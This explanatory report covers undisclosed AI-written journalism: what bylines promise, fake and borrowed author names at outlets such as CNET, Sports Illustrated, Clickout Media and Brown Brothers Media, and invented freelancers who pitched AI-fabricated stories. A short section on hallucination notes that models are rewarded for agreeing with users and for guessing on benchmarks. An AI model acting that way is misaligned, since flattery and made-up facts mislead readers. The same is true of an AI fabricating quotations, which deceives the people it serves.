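# Undisclosed AI authorship in journalism and the accountability of sources

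## What does a byline promise, and what counts as undisclosed AI authorship?

Undisclosed AI authorship is the publication of text that an AI system wrote, in whole or in substantial part, without telling the reader. Some news outlets have published AI-written articles under the names of people who do not exist, and others have used the names of real journalists who had no part in the work. Some reporters and columnists have filed AI-written text as their own. The practice became easy after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot that could write a passable news story on request. Much of the debate is about what a reader may fairly conclude from a byline, the name printed on an article as its author.

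### What a reader can infer from a name

The large news agencies have written down what a byline is for. The Associated Press's published standards, *Telling the Story*, say, "A byline tells the reader who wrote the story." The agency's journalists may sign a story with a dateline, the place name at the head of a report, only if they were in that place. Reuters' *Standards & Values* has a similar rule and explains that readers assume the writer was there.

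Both agencies allow bylines for people who did not write the text. Reuters lets a byline go to a reporter whose material a desk colleague wrote up, and the Associated Press gives bylines to photographers and video journalists who supplied "information without which there would be no story". A byline is therefore largely a promise that the named person gathered the facts firsthand. It also makes that person responsible for what the story says. An Associated Press reporter who reuses a few lines of background from a colleague's older story, for example, answers for their accuracy.

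Press Watch, a site that criticises political coverage, likewise holds reporters personally responsible for whatever appears under their bylines, but it puts most of the blame for some bad political stories on the editors who assigned and approved them. A byline is therefore only a starting point for finding out who was at fault.

Readers seem to care most about a byline when they already doubt the story. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Building reader trust with enhanced reporter bios*, Edmund Lee, an editor at The New York Times who worked on its expanded reporter biographies, said that people who are content with a story do not care who wrote it. People who dislike it, he said, click on the name to find out who the reporter is and what their agenda might be. Lee gave Nieman Lab (2024) the same account, when the paper had expanded a little under 500 biographies for a staff of more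 than 1,700 journalists. This is one newspaper's research on its own readers, but the pattern is believable.

Newspapers adopted bylines slowly, and not because readers asked for them. Zvi Reich, a communications researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, traced the growth of bylines through more than 12,000 articles in The New York Times and The Times of London. It took over 70 years, according to *Researcher reveals newspapers' historic resistance to granting reporters' bylines* (2010), a summary of the study. The papers at first avoided names to keep an authoritative, "god-like" voice. They then credited news agencies and generic staff writers, later a chosen few of their own reporters, and eventually nearly everyone. Reich's study, *Constrained authors* (2010), attributes the last step to journalists' pressure for public acclaim, so accountability to the reader looks partly like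 a by-product. Still, the connection between bylines and accountability was familiar long before. Anthony Trollope's *On Anonymous Literature* (1865) described publishing under one's true name as taking on a responsibility, and observed that the people who produced newspapers and reviews had never generally done so.

The condition that matters to the reader is source accountability. A claim meets it when people can question someone identifiable about the claim, and that person must correct it if it is wrong and faces consequences for the error, such as a reprimand, a lost job or court-ordered damages. Philosophers of assertion have stricter accounts of the responsibilities a speaker takes on by stating something as true, but this working definition is enough to sort most cases in journalism.

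### Newspapers without names

Nothing in that definition requires a printed name. The Economist, published since 1843, leaves its articles unsigned apart from special reports and the farewell editorials of retiring editors. It explained on a page archived in October 2021 that several people often work on an article, that the paper speaks with a collective voice, and that what is written matters more than who writes it. "As an anonymous newspaper, we have to be especially beyond reproach," it wrote, and the same page describes its rules. A research department checks every article, and authors must be ready to hand over their source material and respond to questions. No story runs while a query is open. Online corrections should state what was wrong, what changed and when, and a journalist who breaks the rules on conflicts of interest can lose their job. These rules provide each part of source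 accountability at the level of the institution, though the paper's own description of them does not establish how well it follows them.

*Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) reported that The Economist still prints no bylines but has spent millions of pounds on a video series meant to make its journalists recognisable. A spokesperson presented the series as a showcase of human intelligence at a time when AI is everywhere.

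Wire copy, the text that news agencies sell to other outlets, is a more ordinary example. The Dish's *A Short History Of The Byline* (2012) quotes the media critic Jack Shafer, who recalled that newspapers routinely cut the bylines from agency stories to distinguish them from their own. The Associated Press itself leaves some short items on speeches, games and announcements unsigned. In both cases the agency's name replaces the reporter's. A pen name can work similarly if an editor knows who is behind it, because the editor can pass on a reader's question and stop commissioning the writer.

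Anonymity has also had less respectable uses. James Wilson, the founder of The Economist, wrote nearly all of its first few issues alone, as "we". According to The Economist, unsigned and pseudonymous articles helped early newspapers look better staffed than they were. This misled readers about how many people worked there, but they still had someone to complain to.

The same reasoning applies to a house byline, which credits a desk or the publication ("Editorial Team", for example). It is about as accountable as an unsigned piece in The Economist if editors check the article and will correct any errors, and not accountable at all if nobody does. Readers cannot tell from the published text which is the case.

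### The people whom the author quotes

Readers trust the author, and the author trusts the people quoted. Either kind of trust can be misplaced without the other. A real reporter may quote someone who does not exist, and an article under an invented author's name may quote real people accurately.

Reuters prefers named sources because they are responsible for the information they provide, though the agency remains liable for its accuracy. When a source is unnamed, Reuters takes sole responsibility. The Associated Press requires a manager to know who an anonymous source is, and a story with anonymous sources must carry a reporter's byline. Reuters also tells its staff that a source's agreement is with the agency, not the reporter, and asks them to consider whether the person they are communicating with might be an imposter.

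Edikan Umoh, in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026), divides recent AI cases by the outlet's role. Some outlets relied on fake journalism intentionally, some let it through because of poor editorial oversight, and some were fooled by cleverly packaged fake writers or sources. Fake writers and fake sources require different checks. Checking a contributor's identity will catch an invented freelancer, but someone has to contact the quoted expert to catch an invented one in a genuine reporter's story.

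### How a language model writes, and why it gets facts wrong

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next words. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then adjust it towards responses that people rate as helpful. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that such a model therefore predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. A hallucination is a false statement, quotation or reference that a model produces as if it were fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed that the first stage of training creates pressure towards such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but facts such as birthdays follow none. In a simplified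 setting, Kalai and colleagues proved that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces the errors, but most popular tests for comparing models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore one that abstains when unsure.

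*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model hallucinates on some possible input. Training on human ratings also rewards models for agreeing with the user, because raters prefer agreement.

News is very vulnerable to this kind of error because facts such as a council vote or a witness's words may appear only once in the training text, or not at all. A search tool or the reporter's notes give a model a better source for these facts. Without either, it may make up a detail that reads like reporting.

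### From spell-checking to full generation

The mildest use of AI is a spelling or grammar check on finished copy, which hardly anyone would call AI authorship. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, count it among the limited uses that can improve an article. In translation, the machine chooses every word, but the claims remain the original author's, and anyone who reads both languages can compare the texts. Summarising a long report goes further, because deciding what to leave out is an editorial judgement and the summary may add a claim that the report doesn't make. Next is drafting, where a reporter supplies notes or a press release and the system writes the article. In full generation, a person supplies little more than a topic, and the system supplies the facts as well as the words.

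Serious disputes about authorship begin when a model drafts the text. News agency conventions offer some defence of the practice. If a correspondent can keep the byline on a story that a colleague at the desk wrote up, then a reporter who did the interviews, gave the notes to a model and checked every line has a fair claim to sign the article. The objection is that a byline tells the reader who wrote the story. The colleague at the desk was also a second person who could query an odd detail and later explain what they had changed. When a model adds something that was never in the notes, the reporter's own reading of the draft may be the only safeguard. The defence is weaker still for opinion columns, because a columnist often has little reporting to vouch for and readers come for that person's reasoning and phrasing.

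Disclosure and accountability can also exist without each other. A reporter who thoroughly checks an AI draft and publishes it without mentioning the AI has published undisclosed AI authorship, but readers can still hold that reporter to every claim. If an outlet labels an article as AI-generated but has nobody check it, the AI's role is disclosed, but there may still be no one who can explain to readers where a claim came from. A further legal question is editorial responsibility, meaning whether a person or organisation has agreed to answer for the text.

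There is also no agreed measure of a "substantial part", and outsiders can rarely reconstruct how an article was written. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 newspaper articles through Pangram, a detector that estimates from the wording alone whether an AI system wrote a text. It labelled some articles as AI-generated throughout and others as mixed, with both human and machine passages. Mixed articles made up more than two-fifths of those flagged, and the researchers say they cannot infer what role the AI played in them. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the team examined by hand disclosed any use of AI.

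### Automated reports and human fabricators

Machine-written news is older than language models. In 2014 the Associated Press began to automate its stories on companies' quarterly earnings with software from Automated Insights. People wrote the templates, and the program filled them with figures from a financial data supplier. Coverage grew from about 300 companies a quarter to several thousand, and each automated story ended with a line explaining how it was produced. No reporter wrote or signed the individual stories, but the agency could still account for them, because a wrong figure had to come from the data or the template, and it could trace and correct both. The newspaper group Advance Publications also discloses its use of AI for weather reports, and Russell and colleagues found signs of AI use in 81% of its weather articles.

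Fabrication also predates AI. Stephen Glass invented people for articles in The New Republic, and in one case a software company, for which he built a website to allay the magazine's doubts. A reporter at Forbes exposed that story in 1998. Jayson Blair of The New York Times filed reports in 2002 and 2003 from places he had not visited. Claas Relotius, a prize-winning reporter at the German magazine Der Spiegel, admitted in 2018 to making up scenes and characters, after his colleague Juan Moreno went to find the people in a story the two had written together. All three reporters described people they had not met or events they had not seen, but the byline still named the person who wrote the article. Editors could confront that person, and all three lost their jobs.

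Language models have made fabrication faster and cheaper. Relotius published about 60 articles in Der Spiegel over some seven years. Umoh's article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into a single company that published thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas, many with made-up credentials. Glass had to build his fake website by hand, but a website, an author's portrait or an expert's emailed answers can now be faked in a few minutes, which makes it worthwhile to fake stories too minor for a human fabricator to bother with. Exposure ended Blair's career in newspapers, whereas a publisher can delete a persona and lose almost nothing. The deception still depends, as it did in 1998, on plausible details that nobody checks, and a visit like Moreno's to the people in the story would still expose much of it.

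## Why do publishers put invented or borrowed names on machine-written articles?

The first case to attract wide attention involved no invented author. In November 2022 CNET, an American technology news site, began testing its own AI system, which it used to draft 77 short explainers on personal finance. CNET drew little attention to the experiment, which became a scandal in January 2023 after critics found factual errors in one of the articles. CNET then audited all 77 and corrected 41, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases at the British trade publication Press Gazette. More than half therefore needed correcting, even though Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, said editors had outlined, expanded and edited the stories before publication. She said only a small number needed substantial changes. CNET paused the tool, changed the byline to "CNET Money"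 and made its AI notice easier to see.

In November 2023 Futurism reported that several of Sports Illustrated's product reviewers did not exist. One reviewer's portrait was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated headshots, and his biography said he had "spent much of his life outdoors". Two of Futurism's sources said that the text of the reviews was AI-generated too. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, blamed AdVon Commerce, which had supplied the reviews. Arena removed them and ended the partnership, but denied that AI had written them. AdVon had assured Arena that people wrote and edited every review, and that some writers used pen names to protect their privacy.

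Nobody has settled that dispute. AdVon later said that it used AI for some publishers, but not for Sports Illustrated. Futurism conceded that this was possible, in a passage quoted on downes.ca, and also reported that AdVon's lawyers had threatened "protracted litigation" over the original story but never sued. Whether or not AI wrote the articles, the false biographies misled readers, because a made-up life outdoors suggested that someone with relevant experience had judged the products. A pen name can protect a writer's privacy without an invented biography.

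Ventures Media, which publishes the Belgian editions of Elle, Marie Claire and Forbes, admitted that AI had written articles credited to individual writers. In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT News found writer profiles on the company's sites with AI-generated portraits, inconsistent details and no contact information. One of these writers, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of Marie Claire Belgique's articles so far that year, and two others with more than half of Elle Belgium's. Ventures Media described this as a limited test by its technical team using "aliases", though those proportions make it hard to call the test limited. After VRT's first enquiry, the company replaced the names with those of the magazines, and the articles now carry a notice that AI generated them.

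### Buying a reputation

Two companies have since made a business of this on a much larger scale. Clickout Media, a marketing company that also trades as Finixio, specialises in search engine optimisation (SEO), or getting web pages to rank highly in search results. Brown Brothers Media is a network of websites run by Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown.

Both start by buying a publication that already has readers and a good standing with Google. A new casino-review site has neither, but a page on an old, trusted site can reach the top of the search results within weeks. Marketers call this tactic parasite SEO. Google prohibits outside companies from exploiting a host site's reputation in this way, but Aftermath's *The Secretive Company Filling Video Game Sites With Gambling And AI*, an eight-month investigation of Clickout, found that the rule is less clear when the company owns the site.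 Ownership is therefore valuable, and Waugh (2026), in *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands*, put the price of one trade title, Gambling Insider, at £12 million or more. The former owner of a sports site sold in 2024 told Waugh that the buyer had "little digital footprint" and paid promptly and in full. The owner did not know that the buyer was Clickout.

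Staff cuts have followed the move to AI. Clickout is believed to have dismissed up to 20 people in early 2026 at three gaming sites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Waugh (2026) reported in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* that Videogamer's staff had been told to reapply for jobs training AI "writers". According to Insider Gaming, departing employees are believed to have had to sign non-disclosure agreements or risk losing their severance pay. Futurism found that dozens of writers at Brown Brothers Media had lost their jobs as the company turned to AI.

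Publishers must have reasons beyond saving on wages, because some of these writers were already paid very little. Staff on Clickout's sites told Waugh they earned as little as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day, which is about $7 an article over 21 working days. AI also removes the limit on how many articles a site can publish, as well as employees who might object. In July 2025 three freelancers at GamesHub, an Australian site that Clickout had bought two months earlier, became suspicious of the other names on the staff page. Every headline on the front page soon read "this site is a scam", and one of the three later took credit. The site was back to normal within about an hour.

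Aftermath saw screenshots of a traffic-light system that Clickout used to record how much AI went into each article, from green for "AI Minor" to red for "AI Significant". It also obtained access to an AI agent built for one of the gaming sites, and several sources said such agents could "emulate the style" of key staff. Most of The Escapist's articles were still "Human Dominant" in early 2026. Former employees believed Clickout kept some reporters on their usual subjects to preserve a site's reputation while it published more casino articles.

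The machine-written articles could be very poor. She Kicks, the website of Britain's oldest women's football magazine, reported the 2026 Women's FA Cup final as a 2-0 win when the score was 4-0. It named the wrong scorers and attributed apparently made-up quotes to a manager who had left the club the year before. Waugh (2026), in *AI reporters churn out error-strewn stories for football websites*, found that the site took the report down quickly, but OneFootball had already republished it.

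### How the money comes in

Clickout's sites earn money by sending readers to online casinos. Kristoffer Holten, an SEO specialist linked to the company, said on a podcast in 2023 that casinos pay either a fixed fee or up to 35% of what those customers lose. At the top rate, a site that cost £12 million would pay for itself only after the customers it sent had lost about £34 million. Many of the articles promote casinos outside Gamstop, the service that lets British gamblers block their own access to betting sites. Some people searching for such casinos presumably signed up to Gamstop because they wanted to stop gambling.

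Brown Brothers Media depends on volume. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, counted many thousands of new AI-generated articles a month across its sites, which cover subjects from space travel to parenting. The company said in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. Outsiders cannot readily verify that figure, but even a little advertising money per page adds up when each additional article costs almost nothing.

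It is unclear how long such a site can keep earning. Google can remove a site from its results, and Clickout has abandoned some titles after that happened, but others have recovered. Google penalised Esports Insider, Clickout appealed, and by June 2026 the site ranked first in Britain for the search "non-gamstop casino", with an estimated 418,000 visits a month. GamesHub's search traffic halved in September 2025, after Aftermath asked Google about the site, and then held steady.

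The accounts do not suggest an easy success either. Finixio reported sales of £40 million and a loss of £3 million for the year to September 2024. For the following year, it reported sales of only £1.97 million and said it had terminated all its employees at the end of 2024 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*). People went on working for Clickout well after that date, so the activity may have moved to other companies.

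Established newspaper groups want gambling money too. Advance Local, which owns Cleveland.com and several large regional papers, published more than 17,000 articles promoting gambling and prediction markets in under five years, according to an analysis by the journalist Judd Legum reported by Columbia Journalism Review. The analysis counted articles by subject and does not show how many AI wrote.

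### What a human name adds

A publisher could run the same casino guides unsigned, and the site's age and reputation would still help them in search results. The name seems to matter mainly because people take it as a sign that a site is genuine. In 2024 The Philadelphia Inquirer asked Matt Jordan, who directs a news literacy programme at Penn State University, how readers could avoid partisan sites that imitate local newspapers. Jordan advised them to look for reporter bylines, a list of editors and an "About" page that names the publisher. This was reasonable advice when staffing a fake newsroom took some effort. By May 2026, WLRN, a public radio station in Miami, had reported on a local site called the South Florida Standard whose listed journalists were all AI creations with portraits and biographies. Their bylines appeared on stories that the site had taken from real outlets and rewritten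 with AI. The site's administrators said they had not meant to plagiarise. Hoodline, another site covering Miami, used names such as "Ethan Anderson" on AI-generated news, and Miami New Times found that byline on a recycled version of its own scoop about a deadly police raid.

Publishers can also use an invented name to suggest expertise. Brown Brothers Media bought Space Daily, a publication more than three decades old, and gave it a writer called "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly an engineer who had spent 15 years designing spacecraft systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Her colleague "Dr. James Whitfield" was supposedly a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, checked both and found that the European agency had no record of Whitfield. NASA declined to comment, but its website did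 not mention Chen. At Videogamer, "Benny Carter" supposedly had a master's degree in media and communications from Oxford. The university had no record of him and told Aftermath that it knew of no such course.

Such credentials are easy to make up and fairly easy to check, but few readers will contact a university to check on a game reviewer. Fake bylines can also fool other organisations. Metacritic, a site that combines critics' scores for games and films, listed a review of Resident Evil Requiem by Videogamer's "Brian Merrygold", whose portrait had a web address containing the words "ChatGPT-Image" and the date the image was created. Metacritic had vetted Videogamer under its previous owners and was relying on that check. After critics noticed signs of AI, Metacritic removed the review and cut ties with Videogamer.

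The benefit in search results is harder to establish. Google advises site owners to use accurate bylines that lead to information about the author, and it tells the people who assess its results to consider the author's experience and expertise. Publishers therefore have an obvious reason to think an engineer's name will help an article about rockets. But Google has also said that adding a byline does not by itself raise a page's ranking. Clickout's sites gained traffic after several changes at once, and nobody has separated the effect of the names from the effects of the sites' reputations or the casino keywords.

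Quartz, a business news site, by contrast gave no biography, photograph or email address for its main byline, Cris Tolomia, who appears to be a real specialist in digital marketing. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles by Tolomia on October 8, 2026, or one every nine minutes of an eight-hour day, on subjects including dog breeds, energy and cybersecurity. Most rewrote other outlets' reporting, and an AI detector scored one feature as entirely AI-written. Redbrick, the Canadian software company that bought Quartz in 2025, appears to care more about its newsletters, which still seem to offer original journalism. The previous owner, G/O Media, had also tried AI-generated articles at nearly every site that it went on to sell, according to Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch*. Even if Tolomia is real, the byline suggests far more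 reporting than one person could do.

Clickout may also use invented staff to hide its real staff. The company's name rarely appears on its sites, and a manager told contributors in an internal chat, "Don't ever reply to anyone asking about any sites". A page of smiling portraits makes a site look open about who runs it while giving readers nobody to contact. Reporting about the company has also been hard to find at times. In June 2026, someone used a spurious US copyright claim to have a second Press Gazette story about Clickout removed from Google's results, as described in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026).

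### Using the names of real reporters

A real journalist's name has an advantage over an invented one because a suspicious reader who looks it up will find a history of published work. But the journalist may also search for their own name and discover that the publisher is using it.

Ben Touati wrote for Clickout's German operation until March 2026, when the company revoked his access and then ended his employment. In late May he found articles under his name that he had not written. They had appeared day after day, before working hours, and contained tags that he recognised as traces of AI. He filed a claim under European data-protection law, and Clickout moved the articles to another person's byline. Waugh (2026) reported this in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* on July 9. Within a week the German edition of Esports Insider had reappeared online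 with 28 articles under Touati's name, all about casinos. Clickout said it used AI "where appropriate in tandem with human checks and edits". It later told Press Gazette it did not own Esports Insider, though several employees said it ran the site.

GamesHub later put the name Peter Morgan on a 2024 article by the journalist Meghann O'Neill, although Morgan's profile said he had started writing for the site in August 2025. Clickout also inserted links to its gambling pages into almost all of the site's old news stories, so former contributors' own articles ended up promoting casinos.

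Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (November 2026) described something similar in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, which covered a group of websites once connected to local papers. They had watched the sites for months for Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news outlet. On centraljersey.com, whose titles have included a weekly founded in 1786, at least three former reporters had author pages with photographs of other people and new stories the reporters had not written. Steven Bassin, who had left almost four years earlier, was credited with a story about the footballer Lionel Messi. Andrew Martins, who last wrote for the papers in 2018, was credited with a July 2026 story about a fall in the stock market, while his award-winning local reporting was missing. He was looking for work at the time and called the experience "extremely disconcerting".

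The evidence that the sites' bylines are false is strong, since the reporters deny writing the stories. The evidence that the sites use AI is more circumstantial, and Billy Penn reports only that they may be using it. The portrait that replaced Ken Downey Jr.'s looked roughly like him, but the one that replaced Mark Rosman's showed a young Black man, although Rosman is an older white reporter. Anyone trying to impersonate Rosman convincingly would have chosen a closer match, so it seems more likely that someone rebuilt the old author pages without much care.

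Carelessness is also the official explanation at Cleveland.com, the website of The Plain Dealer. In September 2026 the reporter Kaitlin Durbin complained on X that a story she had neither written nor reviewed had appeared under her byline during her honeymoon. Cleveland.com added a note that the byline was an error and credited the story to its "Express Desk" instead, which, according to its biography, uses AI tools and has staff review the results. An isolated mistake is plausible here, but the correction came after Durbin had objected in public.

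McClatchy, another American newspaper group, has put reporters' names on AI-written text as a matter of policy. Its "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, produces new versions of existing stories for particular audiences. According to press reports quoted in *If they don’t have the ability in their contract* (spitevillage, 2026), some reporters must accept a shared byline on these versions, and the company intends to use the names of any whose contracts do not let them withdraw. The reporters did at least gather the original facts, but the byline makes them answerable for wording they did not choose and may not want to defend.

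### Does a house byline fix the problem?

Publishers caught using false names have often switched to a house byline. This removes the false claim that Katherine Chen exists, but publishers have varied a good deal in whether anyone has taken responsibility for the article.

CNET had a working newsroom behind its house byline. An identifiable editor explained the errors, and her staff reviewed every article and issued corrections. Cleveland.com's Express Desk is harder to assess from outside, but the site at least acknowledged the mistake in a note. Both meet the conditions that make The Economist's unsigned articles accountable, although CNET's checks before publication were plainly too weak.

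Ventures Media's account is less convincing. When VRT News asked about the invented writers, an executive said that AI had created the articles entirely and that no editor had reviewed them. The articles now carry a notice saying that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. Editors may have done so since, but readers cannot tell whether they did or the publisher only changed the label.

Brown Brothers Media made the fullest admission. Justin Brown told Futurism that until May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not identify real people and some false credentials. "That was wrong," he said. The company says it then stopped using those names, began to remove or correct old articles, and published editorial standards under which human editors approve each piece. But Dupré and Christian found that mass deletions began after they started asking questions. They also found what looked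 like fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". A house byline makes no sense on a personal essay, because a team did not have the experience it describes. Other contributors, who appeared to be real people, published implausible numbers of stories, and the details of their lives changed from one story to the next.

Deleting the old articles stopped them from misleading new readers, but someone who had relied on one of Chen's would find neither the text nor a correction. A newspaper that discovers a fabricator on its staff usually says which stories were false and what was wrong with them, as Der Spiegel did with Claas Relotius.

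At Esports Insider, an "ESI Editorial Team" replaced part of the work of at least five writers who had lost jobs or freelance positions. The detector Pangram scored the team's articles as 100% AI-generated, though this does not prove how the site produced them. The team's biography mentions "automation, data tools, and emerging reporting technologies". Clickout denies owning the site, so a reader with a complaint does not know which company employs the team or whether it has any human members.

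A named editor would help readers more than a team name. Abu-Fadel's report on Esports Insider appeared on The Media Copilot, a site about AI in the media, under the byline "The Copilot", which the site describes as a generative AI writer. According to a note on the post, AI drafted it, and the page lists Abu-Fadel as the human editor, with a biography. A named editor may still edit carelessly, but readers know whom to ask about a doubtful sentence, and the editor's reputation suffers if the answer is poor.

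The most serious harm to Brown Brothers Media came from outside the company. Google had apparently begun to suppress the company's sites in search results, and after Futurism's investigation the company reportedly stopped publishing new articles.

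## How do invented freelancers, columnists and experts get past editors?

Brown Brothers Media and Ventures Media put invented names on their own articles. In other cases outsiders have deceived editors, usually by emailing them a good idea for a story. Freelance journalists have long found work by sending a pitch, a short proposal that describes a story and explains why the writer is the right person for it. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, built his career that way. He used to tell journalism students that an amazing pitch could get them work, because an editor who had never heard of them could see their ability in it. Now a chatbot can write the pitch, the article and polite replies to the editor's questions.

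### From pitch to retraction

In April 2025 Business Insider published two personal essays by "Margaux Blanchard", one about working from home as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. The same month SFGate, a Californian news site, ran a feature by Blanchard on Disneyland's "superfans". Wired, the technology magazine, then accepted a pitch from Blanchard about couples who marry inside video games such as Minecraft.

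In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt quotes Wired's account of what followed. Blanchard answered the editor's notes "promptly and amicably", and nothing seemed wrong until the article was out. Then the writer could not supply enough information for Wired's payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the text through two AI detectors, which both rated it as probably human. A closer look at the details and further emails from the writer convinced Wired that the story was an AI fabrication. Wired withdrew the article two weeks after publication and admitted that it had received neither a proper fact-check nor an edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

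Wired replaced the article with a notice that cited only its "editorial standards", so other editors had no warning. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, also published Blanchard in May. In August, the latest issue of Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, still included a Blanchard article about journalists in Guatemala.

Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long reported features, exposed Blanchard. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reconstructs their exchange. Blanchard offered him a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where death investigators trained on human remains. Furedi could find no trace of the town, which does not exist, and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that "Gravemont doesn't advertise itself" and cited public records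 requests and conversations with former trainees. Furedi asked to see the records requests, but Blanchard ignored the question.

Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which found Blanchard's work at six or more publications. It could not trace many of the people quoted, including a Chicago wedding officiant in the Wired article, and nobody has established who Blanchard was. Business Insider removed its two essays within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's enquiry, and the other outlets removed theirs over the following days.

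Business Insider then reviewed its other personal essays and removed 38 in all. According to Tobitt, The Washington Post reported that the site had also replaced 19 people's author pages with editor's notes. *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) published a memo in which the editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, cited "concerns about the authors’ identity or veracity" and told staff that no news articles were affected.

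The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* shows that simple checks could have caught some of these authors. "Tim Stevensen" wrote that he had two daughters and a son in one essay, then mentioned "sons" in another four months later. His photograph with his daughters had already appeared in a British newspaper, beside another man's essay about his stepdaughters. A picture of another author's home outside Houston actually showed a new house for sale in Dallas. An editor who read Stevensen's seven essays together, or searched for the pictures, would have had good reason to stop publishing him. The oldest deleted essay dated from April 2024, more than a year before anyone outside the publication noticed.

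It is not certain that AI wrote these essays. The Daily Beast's detection software did not flag them, and people may simply have made some of them up for a fee of $200 to $300. A company source pointed out that Business Insider publishes about 70,000 articles a year. A better comparison would be the number of personal essays it publishes by outside contributors, since all the suspect pieces were of that kind, but the company has not given that number.

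### Quotations that sound right

Hune-Brown came across a similar writer in September 2025, after The Local invited pitches about private health care. "Victoria Goldiee" proposed a story on clinics that charge membership fees and claimed to have already interviewed several people, including a well-known Toronto doctor. The pitch listed work for three Canadian publications, and a search turned up articles in The Guardian and the design magazine Dwell. The Local decided to assign the story. Hune-Brown then contacted the doctor, who had never heard of Goldiee, and editors at the Canadian publications, who did not believe Goldiee had ever written for them.

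Blanchard's articles mostly quoted people whom nobody could find, but Goldiee's also quoted real people, who could deny it. Hune-Brown wrote to those quoted in the published articles, and several designers and professors replied that they had never spoken to Goldiee. One of them, the retired law professor Elaine Sutherland, said the quotation attributed to her in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland was uncomfortably close to her own views and "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor, Joshua King, said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected those people to say. Language models are good at producing plausible quotations, so an editor's sense of what is plausible gives little protection against false ones. Another woman, quoted in the Dwell article, could not remember whether she had spoken to Goldiee but was happy with the words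 anyway.

Ten minutes before a planned video call with Hune-Brown, Goldiee changed it to audio only. On the call, the writer said that a personal assistant had interviewed the doctor, and hung up when Hune-Brown mentioned the Scottish professor. Four publications removed Goldiee's articles after Hune-Brown's enquiries. But an actor's publicist confirmed that one published interview had taken place, and Hune-Brown found an awkward, apparently heartfelt essay under the same name from May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. He concluded that Goldiee was probably one real person and not a name shared by a content farm, in which case checking that the writer existed would not have kept the articles from being published.

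The Grind, a volunteer-run Toronto magazine, found that writers also faked evidence for their sources. According to The Grind's *Catching Junk AI Stories*, its editors received more than 50 pitches for a food issue in 2025, accepted about 24 and came to suspect that AI had written seven of the articles. One writer vividly described the smell of turmeric and cardamom in a suburban restaurant, but admitted when questioned that the places and characters were "fictional composites". Others supplied made-up addresses and the kind of fake telephone numbers used in films. One supposed expert answered emails about arranging a video call but never joined it. An editor who uses only the contact details a writer provides may be corresponding with the writer. The Grind caught the articles before printing, but doing so caused a week's delay.

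### Borrowed reputations

An editor who doubts a new writer will usually look for earlier work. Science, the American research journal and magazine, published an article about how heartbeats affect the brain from someone impersonating the British science journalist Caroline Williams. A search for earlier work would have turned up Williams's long career. The editors discovered the deception three months later, when they saw Williams's online warnings. In September 2026 Science removed the article, which AI seems to have written.

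The editors and the scientists in the story had dealt with the false Williams only by email. Tobitt reports that Science had found no specific errors, though two of the quotations had appeared in earlier articles by other writers. The impostor had evidently contacted some real sources, so a fact-checker who called them might have found nothing wrong. A better test would have been to write to an address on the real Williams's website, or to an editor who had worked with her. An impostor posing as the financial journalist Ruth Jackson-Kirby also approached the website Finance Buzz, using an email address much like hers.

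Unlike invented writers, Williams is a real person, and the impersonation has harmed her. Her impersonator has pitched to at least six publications. After seeing the first draft sent to Science, which she called "dry, clunky and badly written", Williams said that an editor who received such work under her name would never commission her again.

Invented writers start with no reputation, but each published article makes the next one easier to place. "Daniel Robson", supposedly a Canadian journalist specialising in extremism and crime, appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian outlets. Policy Options, the magazine of a Canadian research institute, accepted an article from him partly because other outlets had already published him. Its editor-in-chief, Les Perreaux, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Robson's cooperation through nearly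 a month of editing had also reassured Perreaux.

Another editor had received a much cruder version of this from Blanchard. When he asked for published work, Blanchard sent two academic papers with the name Blanchard covering the authors' names. The editor rejected the pitch, but admitted that he might have been fooled if he had seen Blanchard's later bylines in well-known publications.

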